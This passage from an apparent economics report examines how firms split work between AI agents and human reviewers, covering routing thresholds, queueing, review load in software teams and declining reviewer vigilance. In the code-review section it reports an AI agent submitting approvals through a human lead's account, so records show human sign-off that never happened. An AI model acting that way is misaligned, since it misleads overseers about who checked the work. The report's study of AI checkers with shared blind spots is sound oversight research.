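V(x) summarises everything that affects the person's accuracy, including knowledge, effort and bias, so the firm doesn't have to measure these separately. This assumes that the AI's message affects accuracy only through the probability it conveys. For example, someone who sees "0.7" must do as well, on average, as someone who learns that the AI's figure is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. If the assumption holds, a firm can collect data under one policy and predict how accurate people would be under policies it hasn't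 tried. The shape of V(x) also helps a firm decide how much to tell people. If the curve is convex (bends upwards), people do best when they see the exact probability for every case they receive.

The rule treats people's time as free. To include its cost, a firm would pass a case on only if

[V(x) − max{x, 1 − x}]·L > k.

This formula is a more general version of the break-even test. If x is the probability that an invoice is correct, and a reviewer finds a share c of the errors and never rejects a correct invoice, then V(x) − x equals c·(1 − x), and the formula reduces to the break-even test, c·p·L > k.

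### The fact-checking experiment

To estimate V(x), Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 people in the United States in July 2024 through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person judged 30 statements from a database of claims based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. Participants saw the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, gave of each statement being true, and they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and making their own probability estimates more accurate gave them a better chance of winning 20 dollars.

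Participants got 73.5 per cent of the statements right and would have got 73.3 per cent by copying GPT-4o, but whether they did better than it depended on the probability GPT-4o gave. Where that probability was 0.5, no better than chance, people were right 62 per cent of the time. Where it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following GPT-4o, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out for themselves. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1.

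In September 2024 the researchers used these results to design five policies and tested them on 2,000 new participants. Each participant judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, AI's probability shown | AI below 0.33 and above 0.69; people decide the rest and see the probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automation, probability hidden | AI below about 0.4 and above 0.68; people see only the average for the cases they get | 74.8% | 74.7% |
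| No automation, probability shown | People decide every case | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| "Stoplight" | People decide every case and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No automation, no AI help | People decide every case and know only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who decided every case with GPT-4o's help. Nearly all of this gain came from sending the right cases to people. Showing them the AI's probability on those cases added 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A firm that required a human decision in every case would have been slightly less accurate here than one that let GPT-4o decide everything.

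The predictions were quite accurate. The largest error was for people without any AI help, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements GPT-4o was sure about were also easier for people. This slightly violates the assumption behind V(x). The ranking matched the predictions except that the stoplight scored 0.2 points higher than showing people the exact probability, a difference that could easily be chance.

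### A better model, and other kinds of work

GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from mid-2026, and gave it web search. They kept the 2024 estimate of V(x) and collected new AI assessments of 5,000 statements. Sol alone gets 86.4 per cent right. People who decide every case with Sol's assessment would get 83.0 per cent. The best mixture of automated and human decisions reaches 86.7 per cent and sends 13.9 per cent of the statements to people, compared with 45.5 per cent under GPT-4o. The improvement over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4, because people are barely better than the AI on most of the cases they still receive.

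The value of a gain of 0.4 percentage points depends on how much an error costs. Among 1,000 statements, people would decide 139 and the firm would get about four more correct answers. At the wholesaler's prices, those 139 checks would cost 556 dollars and avoiding four errors would save 2,000. If an error cost only 50 dollars, the same checks would save about 200 dollars, less than they cost.

The new estimate is uncertain for several reasons. No new participants took part, and people might treat a much better AI differently. Sol gave its probabilities in words and often rounded them, which makes them less precise. The database also contains errors. When the researchers checked 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with it, they found 12 wrong or ambiguous entries and 8 real mistakes by Sol. If that proportion held for all of Sol's apparent errors, its true error rate would be nearer 5 per cent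 than 14, but 20 cases are too few to be confident of that.

It is less clear how far the results apply outside fact-checking. The participants were amateurs who spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement. In earlier work, Agarwal and other co-authors found nearly the opposite bias in professional radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight and were not overconfident in their own judgement. Errors were also common in the experiment, whereas 98 per cent of the agent's work at the wholesaler is correct. A reviewer there who wrongly rejects even a small share of good invoices could do more harm than good.

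Whether a case should go to a person also depends on how much their evidence overlaps with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a person treats an AI's advice as independent even though both rely partly on the same evidence, so the person counts the shared evidence twice. In the model, the advice improves the person's decisions when the overlap is small. When the overlap is moderate, advice from a strong AI still improves them, but advice from a weak one makes them worse. When the overlap is large, the advice is never worth having, and it is best for the person to decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone.

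The overlap in the fact-checking experiment was fairly small, because participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not. It may be much larger in an accounts department. A reviewer who reads the same purchase order and delivery note as the agent can add little unless the agent has misread them or the reviewer can get other evidence, such as by phoning the warehouse. Amin and colleagues point out that evidence shared by the reviewer and the agent typically breaks the assumption behind V(x), which makes predictions less reliable for policies the firm has not tried.

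The method is therefore more useful to the wholesaler than the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.69. The firm could show reviewers the agent's score on a set of old invoices for which it knows the right answers, record their decisions and estimate its own curve. It would need to include plenty of invoices with errors, and then adjust for errors being much rarer in ordinary work.

### Routine work at the bottom, exceptions at the top

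Economists studied how firms route difficult cases long before AI agents existed. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) shows that a hierarchy is a natural way to organize work when it is hard to find out in advance who can solve which problem. Workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the exceptional ones to specialists, who then don't have to spend their time on routine work. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg survey research on such hierarchies in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* and report that the early empirical studies supported many of the theory's main implications.

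Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a version of this model. Each worker solves a share z of problems without help. Every request for help takes up a fraction h of the specialist's time, whether or not the specialist has the answer. One specialist can therefore support n workers, where

h × n × (1 − z) = 1.

If a request takes a tenth of the time a worker spends on a job and workers solve 90 per cent of problems, n is 100. If they solve 95 per cent, n is 200. A small improvement in workers' knowledge can double the number of workers a specialist supports.

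The AI can act as a worker, doing the routine jobs and passing what it cannot solve to a person, as the invoice agent does, or as a problem solver, advising people who do the routine jobs. Ide and Talamàs find that the effect on people's work depends on how much the AI knows. A basic AI, which knows as much as someone who used to be a worker, pushes people out of routine work and into problem solving. An advanced AI, which knows as much as a former specialist, moves people with mid-level knowledge from problem solving into routine work, because the least knowledgeable workers now turn to the AI for help. If technology or regulation restricts AI to giving advice, the least knowledgeable people gain most, but the economy produces less than it would with AI that can also work independently.

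The model puts all knowledge on a single scale, so whoever knows more can solve everything the other can. A firm would then never ask a person to help an AI that knows more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead gives each problem two dimensions, and a solver has to master both. A person and an AI can then each solve problems that the other cannot. Letting one try first saves the other's time, and combining their knowledge can solve problems that neither could solve alone. At the wholesaler, the agent might spot that an invoice and a delivery note differ by ten chairs, while a clerk remembers that this supplier always sends large orders in two vans. The clerk may be worth asking even if the agent is better at almost every part of the job. This also suggests that a case should go to the person with the missing knowledge, who may work in the warehouse and not in accounts.

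### Who makes the final decision

A firm that sends a case to a person must still choose whether the person or the AI decides it. The wholesaler could let a flagged payment go ahead unless the reviewer finds a reason to stop it, or hold it until the reviewer approves it. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, compare these arrangements by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority.

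The AI takes the boss's place and identifies the firm's best option with probability E, at no further cost. The person takes the subordinate's place and succeeds with probability e, which rises with effort. As before, the best option is worth B to the firm and the person's favourite only α·B. The firm's payoffs are

- person decides: e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B
- AI decides: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

If e were the same in both cases, the firm would never do worse by letting the AI decide. But people have more reason to investigate when the decision is theirs, which raises e. The firm has to weigh the AI's better alignment with its goals against the person's extra effort.

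Suppose α is 0.9, the person values the AI's choice half as much as their own, and their effort has a quadratic cost that would lead them to choose an e of 0.8 without AI. The firm would then earn 0.72B without AI. With an AI that finds the best option 60 per cent of the time (E = 0.6), the firm earns 0.77B if the person decides. If the AI decides, the person's e drops to 0.32 and the firm earns slightly less than 0.72B, so it would be better off without the AI. If E rises to 0.9, letting the AI decide becomes slightly better for the firm, which earns 0.907B compared with 0.900B if the person decides.

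Athey and colleagues find conditions in which a firm would choose a less reliable AI over a better one it could have, because the better one would discourage the person too much. A later section covers the evidence on how strongly real reviewers respond this way. Under the model, the wholesaler has a reason to hold flagged payments until a reviewer approves them while the agent is still weak on such cases, and to reconsider as the agent improves.

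### How routing goes wrong

In the basic versions of these models, an AI that lacks the answer asks for help or makes no recommendation instead of giving a wrong answer. Real agents often make errors with complete confidence, and a rule that relies on confidence lets those errors through. If the agent takes two copies of a bill for two separate deliveries, it may give both a score of 0.99, and it has no reason to ask for help because nothing looks unclear. Holmström argues that such errors are especially hazardous in a workflow because polished output is easier to accept and harder to contest. The wholesaler can catch some of them with rules that do not depend on the agent's assessment, such as a program that flags any two bills from the same supplier for the same amount. Checking a random sample lets the firm estimate how many remain.

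Conditions also change. Suppose a large supplier redesigns its invoices, the agent starts reading the wrong column, and the error rate among unflagged invoices rises from 0.67 to 2 per cent. The monthly loss from those invoices rises from 30,000 to 90,000 dollars, and checking all of them would now save more than it costs. The agent's scores may look the same, and the rules may still flag 1,000 invoices. But in the random sample of 200, reviewers would find an average of 3.6 errors instead of 1.2. If the firm investigates whenever they find four or more, it has roughly an even chance of noticing the change in any given month, and a false alarm about once every two and a half years. It could notice sooner by taking a larger sample for a few weeks after any change it knows about.

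Agarwal and colleagues note that a firm can recalibrate an AI's scores as long as its data shift slowly. For sudden changes, Holmström recommends that managers formally reapprove an agent's authority after a new model, a new integration, a change of policy or an unexplained shift in how often people overrule it. He would also treat every increase in an agent's independence as a new decision that needs its own evidence, because success at one step of a process is a poor guide to success at the next.

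Sometimes a firm sets its thresholds to suit its staffing. Suppose the wholesaler's reviewers have time for only 600 of the 1,000 flagged invoices, and a manager raises the threshold until the backlog disappears. If the 400 invoices that no longer reach a reviewer contain 20 errors, the firm saves 1,600 dollars in checking but loses 9,000 dollars that careful checks would have saved. It would do better to pay for 40 more hours of review. Raising the threshold is sensible for a week when two reviewers are ill, because the others should use their limited hours on the invoices with the largest expected losses, but there is a danger that nobody will lower it again. Holmström argues that thresholds for passing cases to people will drift upwards over time, but he has no data on how often this happens.

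Managers' own preferences also affect where the line is drawn. Antoine Buteau summarises a 2026 Harvard Business School paper in which Colaiacovo and Koning surveyed 199 founders of North American technology start-ups about customer service. Founders who agreed on how many enquiries AI could handle as well as a skilled person still differed widely in their willingness to let it work alone. Compared with pessimistic information about AI's performance, optimistic information raised founders' estimates by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4 points, but most of the differences between founders remained. Some may have had good reasons for reluctance, such as customers who would be unusually angry about a mistake. A firm can include such a reason in its estimate of L, where other people can question it. If the wholesaler records the error rate, loss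 and catch rate behind each threshold, any manager who later wants to change it will at least have to say which number is wrong.

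## How much review work results and who carries it

Every threshold a firm sets for its AI agent creates work for people. The review load is the amount of checking and exception handling people do and how it is divided among them. At the wholesaler, running the agent on twice as many invoices costs little, but checking twice as many takes twice as many hours.

### Why checking becomes the expensive part

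Suppose the agent costs 10 cents an invoice to run, or 1,000 dollars a month. Carefully checking every invoice costs 40,000 dollars a month. Halving the price of running the agent would save the wholesaler 500 dollars a month, while halving the time each check takes would save 20,000 dollars.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this difference. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result depends on people, so it has no such tendency to fall. For a given task it is

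w·t/S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, and S is the expert's stock of relevant experience. Even errors on invoices differ a good deal in t. A supplier's next statement may reveal a duplicate payment within weeks, but a missed discount can go unnoticed for years.

As automation gets cheaper, firms can hand agents more tasks than people can afford to verify. A firm may still profit from doing so, especially if its customers or the public bear part of the damage. Catalini and colleagues conclude that people's capacity to verify, rather than the supply of AI, limits how much useful work an economy gets from agents. They see early signs of this in the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, whose results people can judge in seconds.

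The argument is theoretical and assumes that the cost of checking will continue to depend on human time. The wholesaler might reduce that time from 6 minutes to 4 per check by showing the invoice, purchase order and delivery note side by side.

### When AI checks AI

A second AI that did the checking would loosen the tie much more. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by writing the cost of verification as

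min{w·t/S, ξ/K},

where K is computing power and ξ is a constant. Once computing power is plentiful enough, the second term is the smaller one, and nearly every task looks affordable to verify. They consider this an illusion if the checker shares the agent's weaknesses, because it will then miss the same errors.

Suppose the wholesaler buys an AI checker that also costs 10 cents an invoice, never raises a false alarm and finds 80 per cent of ordinary errors. If all the agent's 200 monthly errors are ordinary ones, the checker misses 40. The firm's total cost is then 21,000 dollars, about half the 41,000 it would pay if people checked only the flagged invoices. But if half of the errors come from a weakness that the agent and the checker share, and the checker finds only 10 per cent of those, it misses 110 errors in all and the total cost rises to 56,000 dollars.

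Even in the second case, the checker saves the firm 44,000 dollars compared with no checks. The danger is that the wholesaler tests it on ordinary errors, measures a catch rate of 80 per cent and dismisses its reviewers. The monthly comparison of payments with what arrived at the warehouse would reveal the shared errors.

### A queue of exceptions

As long as people handle the exceptions, a slight shortage of reviewer hours can cause long delays. The wholesaler's agent processes 10,000 invoices in a working month of 160 hours, or 62.5 an hour. A reviewer who spends 6 minutes on each check clears 10 exceptions an hour.

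A standard queueing model shows how long an exception takes to clear. It assumes that exceptions arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. Checking times follow an exponential distribution, which means that most are short and a few are very long. The reviewer does nothing else, handles exceptions in order and leaves the backlog for the next morning. If λ exceptions arrive an hour and the reviewer can clear μ an hour, the mean time from arrival to clearance, in working hours, is

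1/(μ − λ).

| Share of invoices that are exceptions | Exceptions per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average number waiting or being checked | Mean time to clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 6.25 | 63% | 1.7 | 16 minutes |
| 12 per cent | 7.5 | 75% | 3 | 24 minutes |
| 14 per cent | 8.75 | 88% | 7 | 48 minutes |
| 15 per cent | 9.375 | 94% | 15 | 96 minutes |
| 16 per cent | 10 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

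When exceptions rise from 10 to 15 per cent of invoices, the reviewer has 50 per cent more work, but each exception takes six times as long to clear, including waiting time. The reviewer goes from being busy 63 per cent of the time to 94 per cent, which leaves little time to catch up after a difficult case or a sudden rush, so each delay carries over to the cases behind it.

The figures in the table are long-run averages. If the reviewer starts with no backlog, a queue at 15 per cent takes several weeks to reach its average length, so a manager who tries a lower threshold for three days may see nothing wrong. The times also depend on the assumptions. If every check took exactly 6 minutes, the mean time would rise from 11 to 51 minutes instead of from 16 to 96. If invoices arrived in large batches, such as at the end of the month, the delays would be longer.

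If the wholesaler added the 500 invoices from new suppliers to the 1,000 it already flags, the share it flags would rise from 10 to 15 per cent. Under the break-even test, checking those 500 invoices gains the firm 2,500 dollars a month, but the test doesn't account for time spent in the queue. For most invoices this hardly matters, because a supplier who expects payment in 30 days will not notice a delay of an hour and a half, but it would matter for a customer waiting on the phone for a refund.

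A reviewer with a long queue may also hurry. If the reviewer spends 5 minutes on each exception instead of 6, the mean time to clearance falls from 96 minutes to 23. The 1,500 exceptions contain 150 errors. If hurrying lowers the catch rate from 90 to 80 per cent, the firm misses 15 more errors and loses 7,500 dollars, three times what it gained by flagging the extra invoices.

A second reviewer would shorten the mean time to less than 8 minutes and cost 6,400 dollars a month. The two reviewers would be busy with exceptions only 47 per cent of the time. They could spend the rest on work that can wait, such as checking the random sample of unflagged invoices.

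### How many agents one person can supervise

A firm with many agents also has to know how many of them one person can look after. Suppose an agent runs unattended for 54 minutes, then stops and needs 6 minutes of a person's time before it can continue. During those 54 minutes the person can help nine other agents, so one person can supervise ten. In general, the largest number is

(time an agent runs unattended ÷ time it needs from the person) + 1.

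This is an upper limit because it assumes that agents never need the person at the same time. In the queueing model, where agents stop at random times and interruptions vary in length, each of the ten agents waits an average of 12 minutes for the person every time it stops. With five agents, the average wait is about 3 minutes. The rule also leaves out the time a person needs to remember what each agent was doing.

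When the wholesaler's invoice agent finds an exception, it sets the invoice aside and carries on with the next, so its review load is best measured in minutes of work created per hour. This is 37.5 minutes at an exception rate of 10 per cent and 56 minutes at 15 per cent. At either rate, one reviewer could not keep up with two such agents.

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to help cars that are unsure how to proceed, and some have disclosed how many. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. If each assistant helps one vehicle at a time, they can give each vehicle at most 1.4 minutes of help an hour on average.

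But parked cars need little help. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, so if moving cars average 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 are moving at any one time. That makes 17 per assistant, and the limit rises to 3.5 minutes of help per hour of driving. The cars probably need much less than this, since a car blocking a junction cannot wait in a queue and the company has to keep some assistants free.

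These figures are consistent with the rule but do not test it properly, which would require knowing how often cars ask for help and how long each request takes. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated how self-driving vehicle companies use remote assistants. It criticised a lack of transparency and found that safety practices varied widely. A firm should therefore be careful about borrowing a ratio like 43 to 1 from another industry. It can measure how often its own agents need help, and how long each request takes, in a week or two.

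### Review load in a software company

The best measurements of review load come from software development. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which somebody else reviews before the team merges it into the shared code. The software that manages these requests records who submitted, reviewed and merged each one.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, about 90 per cent of new pull requests had the company's AI label.

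| | Before the goal | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% in early 2025 to about 32% a year later, and their number rose about ninefold.

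It is less clear whether this did any harm. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and that developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews may have caught little to begin with. Any damage may also take longer to appear. They warn that their measures miss many defects and don't capture how hard the code will be to maintain, so the results rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

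The company was unusually well placed for this, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. AI-written changes still took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The exact size of AI's effect on output is uncertain because the developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use it, but the review counts come directly from the company's records.

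Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers create extra work. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that teams merged 45.2 per cent of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.4 per cent of those reviewed only by people. It also looked more closely at 98 pull requests that failed after review by AI alone. In most of them, no more than 30 per cent of the AI's feedback was useful. The lower merge rate may have another cause, since pull requests that nobody wants are less likely both to be merged and to attract a human reviewer.

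### Experienced developers review more and write less

An average load per reviewer can hide large differences between reviewers. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) looked at who did the extra reviewing after GitHub, Microsoft's platform for sharing code, released a preview of its Copilot assistant in June 2021. The preview officially supported five programming languages. The researchers compared developers who worked in those languages on Microsoft's open-source projects with developers who used other languages, a year before and a year after the release.

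The quarter of developers who had been most active before Copilot was introduced reviewed 6.5 per cent more pull requests and made 19 per cent fewer changes of their own. The least active quarter made 43.5 per cent more changes. Pull requests also needed 2.4 per cent more work after submission. Copilot seems to have helped occasional contributors write more code, which the experienced developers then had to check.

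The effect on reviewing is small and less certain than the effect on writing. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level in the main statistical model, so chance could fairly easily have produced it. Xu and colleagues estimate that each experienced developer reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer changes. Ten reviews are unlikely to take as long as 164 changes, so reviewing probably explains only part of the decline in changes. Xu and colleagues could not see who used Copilot. The preview only suggested code as people typed, but today's agents write entire pull requests, so the amount of code to review can grow much faster.

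### Code that nobody else reviews

When reviewers have too little time, some work is accepted without their review. Estimates of how often this happens to AI-written code in public projects vary greatly, mainly because researchers count different things.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0 per cent of merged pull requests written by a person together with AI received no outside review or comment, while merged ones written by people alone averaged about five reviews each. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports on a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests by AI agents, of which 79.1 per cent showed no exchange with a reviewer and no corrections by one. That figure may include careful reviews, because a reviewer who reads the code closely, finds nothing wrong and approves it leaves the same record. Results also differed widely by tool. People had visibly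 shaped 29 of the 49 pull requests by Copilot's agent, but only one of the 167 by OpenAI's Codex.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents, including those that nobody merged. Of these, 61 per cent had no recorded review, and AI alone had reviewed most of the others. A person took part in reviewing only 16 per cent. This seems to reflect how little many projects review at all, rather than neglect of AI-written code in particular. In projects with pull requests by both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30 per cent of those by agents and 31 per cent of those by people. The content of human comments differed more, with instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed test, making up about a quarter of comments on agents' work and under 2 per cent of those on other people's work.

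*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the roughly 14 per cent that is normal for code written by people. But for 40.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise. The equivalent at the wholesaler would be for the clerk who starts the agent in the morning to approve its payments too, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

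Some projects are stricter with agents than with people. In five projects covered by *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), teams merged 12 per cent of agents' pull requests that no third party had approved, compared with 61 per cent of people's. Most of the people whose unapproved requests were merged had merged them themselves. Once a third party had approved a pull request, teams merged it about 95 per cent of the time, whether an agent or a person had written it. A firm can therefore keep agents' work from going through unchecked by not giving agents the right to merge or, at the wholesaler, the right to pay.

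A recorded approval does not prove that a person looked at the change, however. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes the financial technology start-up where he is technical lead. From 3 October 2026 the company consistently enforced a rule that somebody other than the author must approve each change to the main code. Over the next two weeks, all 263 merges into that code, excluding routine updates by bots, had such an approval. But 71 of them (27 per cent) had only an approval that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Studies that rely on such records could therefore overestimate how much people review.

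### What the vendors' data add

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, and LinearB, whose products include AI code review, published figures from their customers in 2026. Both companies have an interest in showing that review is a bottleneck.

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers, compares the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most. The median time that pull requests spent in review rose by 441.5 per cent, and the time before a reviewer first looked at them rose by 156.6 per cent. The share merged without any review by a person or an AI also rose by 31.3 per cent. This is a relative increase, so a team that had been merging 10 in every 100 pull requests unreviewed would then merge about 13.

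The comparison cannot show that AI caused these changes, because teams' heaviest use of AI usually came later and much else may have changed in the meantime. Faros also reports only measures that correlated with AI use to a statistically significant degree, so readers don't learn which ones stayed the same. Faros found that incidents per pull request more than tripled, which is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' finding that quality was stable, but the two studies measured different things and the latter had no data on incidents.

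Pearson (2026), writing for LinearB in *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down*, compares AI-written pull requests with those written without AI, rather than comparing periods. The AI-written ones waited over 16 hours on average for a reviewer, while the others waited about 200 minutes. Once a review started, it took 194 minutes for AI-written pull requests and 252 minutes for the others. Teams merged 32.7 per cent of the AI-written pull requests within 30 days and 84.5 per cent of the others.

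Pearson suggests that reviewers put off AI-written code because it is long and nobody clearly owns it, and then look at it only superficially. That may be right, but the data measure only how long reviews took. Reviewers might also finish sooner because they can reject poor code at a glance. The headline in LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) that reviewers are twice as fast with AI-written work exaggerates a reduction of 23 per cent, from 252 to 194 minutes. He et al. found the opposite when comparing similar changes by the same author. The longer wait before review is better supported, since both vendors found that reviewers take longer to start when there is more AI-written work or when the work comes from AI.

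### From the drafter to the expert

Records show how long a review took but not why. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries with experience of reviewing code. Most did not reject AI-written work on principle. They said their willingness to review it depended on whether the contributor had kept it to a manageable size, explained its purpose and tested it, and would answer for it afterwards. If the contributor had not done this work, the reviewer had to, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". The findings come from people's own accounts and their answers to imagined cases, so they help to explain review delays but do not measure them.

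The same shift can happen in an office. Suppose five buyers at the wholesaler each use AI to draft one supplier contract a day, and each saves an hour. The drafts look finished, but the buyers no longer know why every clause is there, so the firm's contracts expert needs 20 more minutes to review each one. The buyers save five hours a day, and the expert has an extra hour and 40 minutes of work. The firm still gains three hours and 20 minutes a day, but if it asked only the buyers how much time AI saved, it would overestimate the gain by half. If the expert's day was already full, contracts would also start to pile up.

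The remaining work can also get harder as agents improve. Suppose that 80 per cent of the wholesaler's exceptions are easy and take 4 minutes each, and 20 per cent are difficult and take 14, for an average of 6. A better agent then handles half of the easy ones. Exceptions fall by 40 per cent, from 1,000 to 600 a month, but review hours fall by only 27 per cent, from 100 to 73, because the average check now takes 7.3 minutes. If the head of accounts cut the reviewer's hours by 40 per cent to match, the reviewer would have 60 hours for 73 hours of work, and the queue would grow every month. The firm can avoid this mistake by timing a sample of checks after each change to the agent, and by timing the difficult ones separately if only its most experienced people can do them.

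## Why people check less as the AI gets better

Even when a firm pays for enough hours of review, the results depend on how carefully people check. Suppose the wholesaler's agent improves, so that it makes errors on 1 per cent of invoices instead of 2, and people still check every invoice. If they still catch 90 per cent of errors, they miss 10 a month instead of 20. If their catch rate drops to 80 per cent, they miss 20, as many as before the agent improved. If it drops to 40 per cent, they miss 60, and the total cost of errors and checking is 70,000 dollars, up from 50,000 before the improvement.

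Reviewers may know that errors are rarer and decide that looking for them is no longer worth the effort. They may try as hard as before but notice less, because their attention drifts when nearly everything is correct. Or they may trust the agent more than it deserves. A firm can find evidence to tell these causes apart if it looks at more than the approvals.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Change most likely to help |
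|---|---|---|
| Saved effort | Reviewers skip documents when little is at stake but check expensive invoices properly | A stronger reason to find errors, such as pay |
| Drifting attention | Reviewers open the documents and take their time but still miss errors | Meeting errors more often |
| Misplaced trust | Reviewers underestimate the agent's error rate, or do worse on the invoices it gets wrong when they can see its answer | Accurate information about its errors, or judging the invoice before seeing its answer |

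When the error rate is below 0.89 per cent, checking every invoice costs the wholesaler more than it saves, so the firm should also want reviewers to check less. The problem arises when checking is no longer worthwhile for the reviewer but still is for the firm.

### How an unbiased worker can cost the firm money

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who knows exactly how good the AI is. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and pass on the result unchecked, or give it to the AI and check the result. More checking finds more errors, with diminishing returns, and a worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. If the AI succeeds with probability a, the worker succeeds with probability w, and checking finds a share φ of the AI's errors, a delegated task succeeds with probability

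a + (1 − a)·φ·w.

The worker weighs this against the effort of checking and redoing. In the basic model, if one task is worth delegating, so are all tasks of the same kind, so a tiny change in ability can move a worker from doing them all by hand to delegating them all.

In the paper's numerical example, the worker succeeds on 75 per cent of tasks and the AI on 65 per cent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the firm, and the firm bears 30 per cent of the cost of the worker's effort. A fast worker spends 1 unit of effort on a task done by hand. Huang and colleagues measure checking ability on a scale from 0 to 1. This worker does best to work by hand with an ability of 0.35, but to delegate and check with an ability of 0.36, which is enough to find a little over a third of the AI's errors. Delegating lowers the success rate from 75 to 74.3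 per cent and the effort from 1 unit to 0.88. The worker gains slightly, but the firm's payoff falls from 7.2 to 7.05, so the firm does worse with the slightly better checker.

The firm can lose much more on a fast worker who checks badly. For a worker with an ability of 0.1, checking isn't worth the effort, which leaves two options.

| Payoff | AI succeeds on 65 per cent | AI succeeds on 70 per cent |
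|---|---|---|
| Worker, by hand | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Worker, delegating unchecked | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Firm, if the worker works by hand | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Firm, if the worker delegates unchecked | 4.9 | 6.2 |

When the AI improves from 65 to 70 per cent, the worker stops working by hand, and the success rate falls from 75 to 70 per cent. The worker loses 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 units but saves a whole unit of effort. The firm loses 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 units and saves only 0.3. With these numbers, the worker gains by delegating to any AI that succeeds on between about 68 and 74 per cent of tasks, but the firm would be better off if the worker kept working by hand.

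In this model, misplaced trust hurts the worker as well as the firm. Suppose the AI succeeds on 65 per cent of tasks but the worker believes it succeeds on 70 per cent. The worker delegates without checking, the firm's payoff falls to 4.9, and the worker's own payoff falls from 3.5 to 3.1. This worker would act differently if they knew the AI's true success rate. A worker who skips checking to save effort already knows that rate, so to influence them the firm would have to change what they gain from a success or from checking.

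Huang and colleagues chose the numbers to make the thresholds visible, so a firm can learn little from them about the size of its own losses. The jump also becomes gradual if delegating gets harder as a person delegates more of the work, although the firm can still lose. To show how a firm might estimate the model, they use records of one clinician who read X-rays with and without AI. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case and got 15 of 38 cases entirely right instead of 17. That fits the theory, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and they offer it as an illustration rather than a test.

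### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

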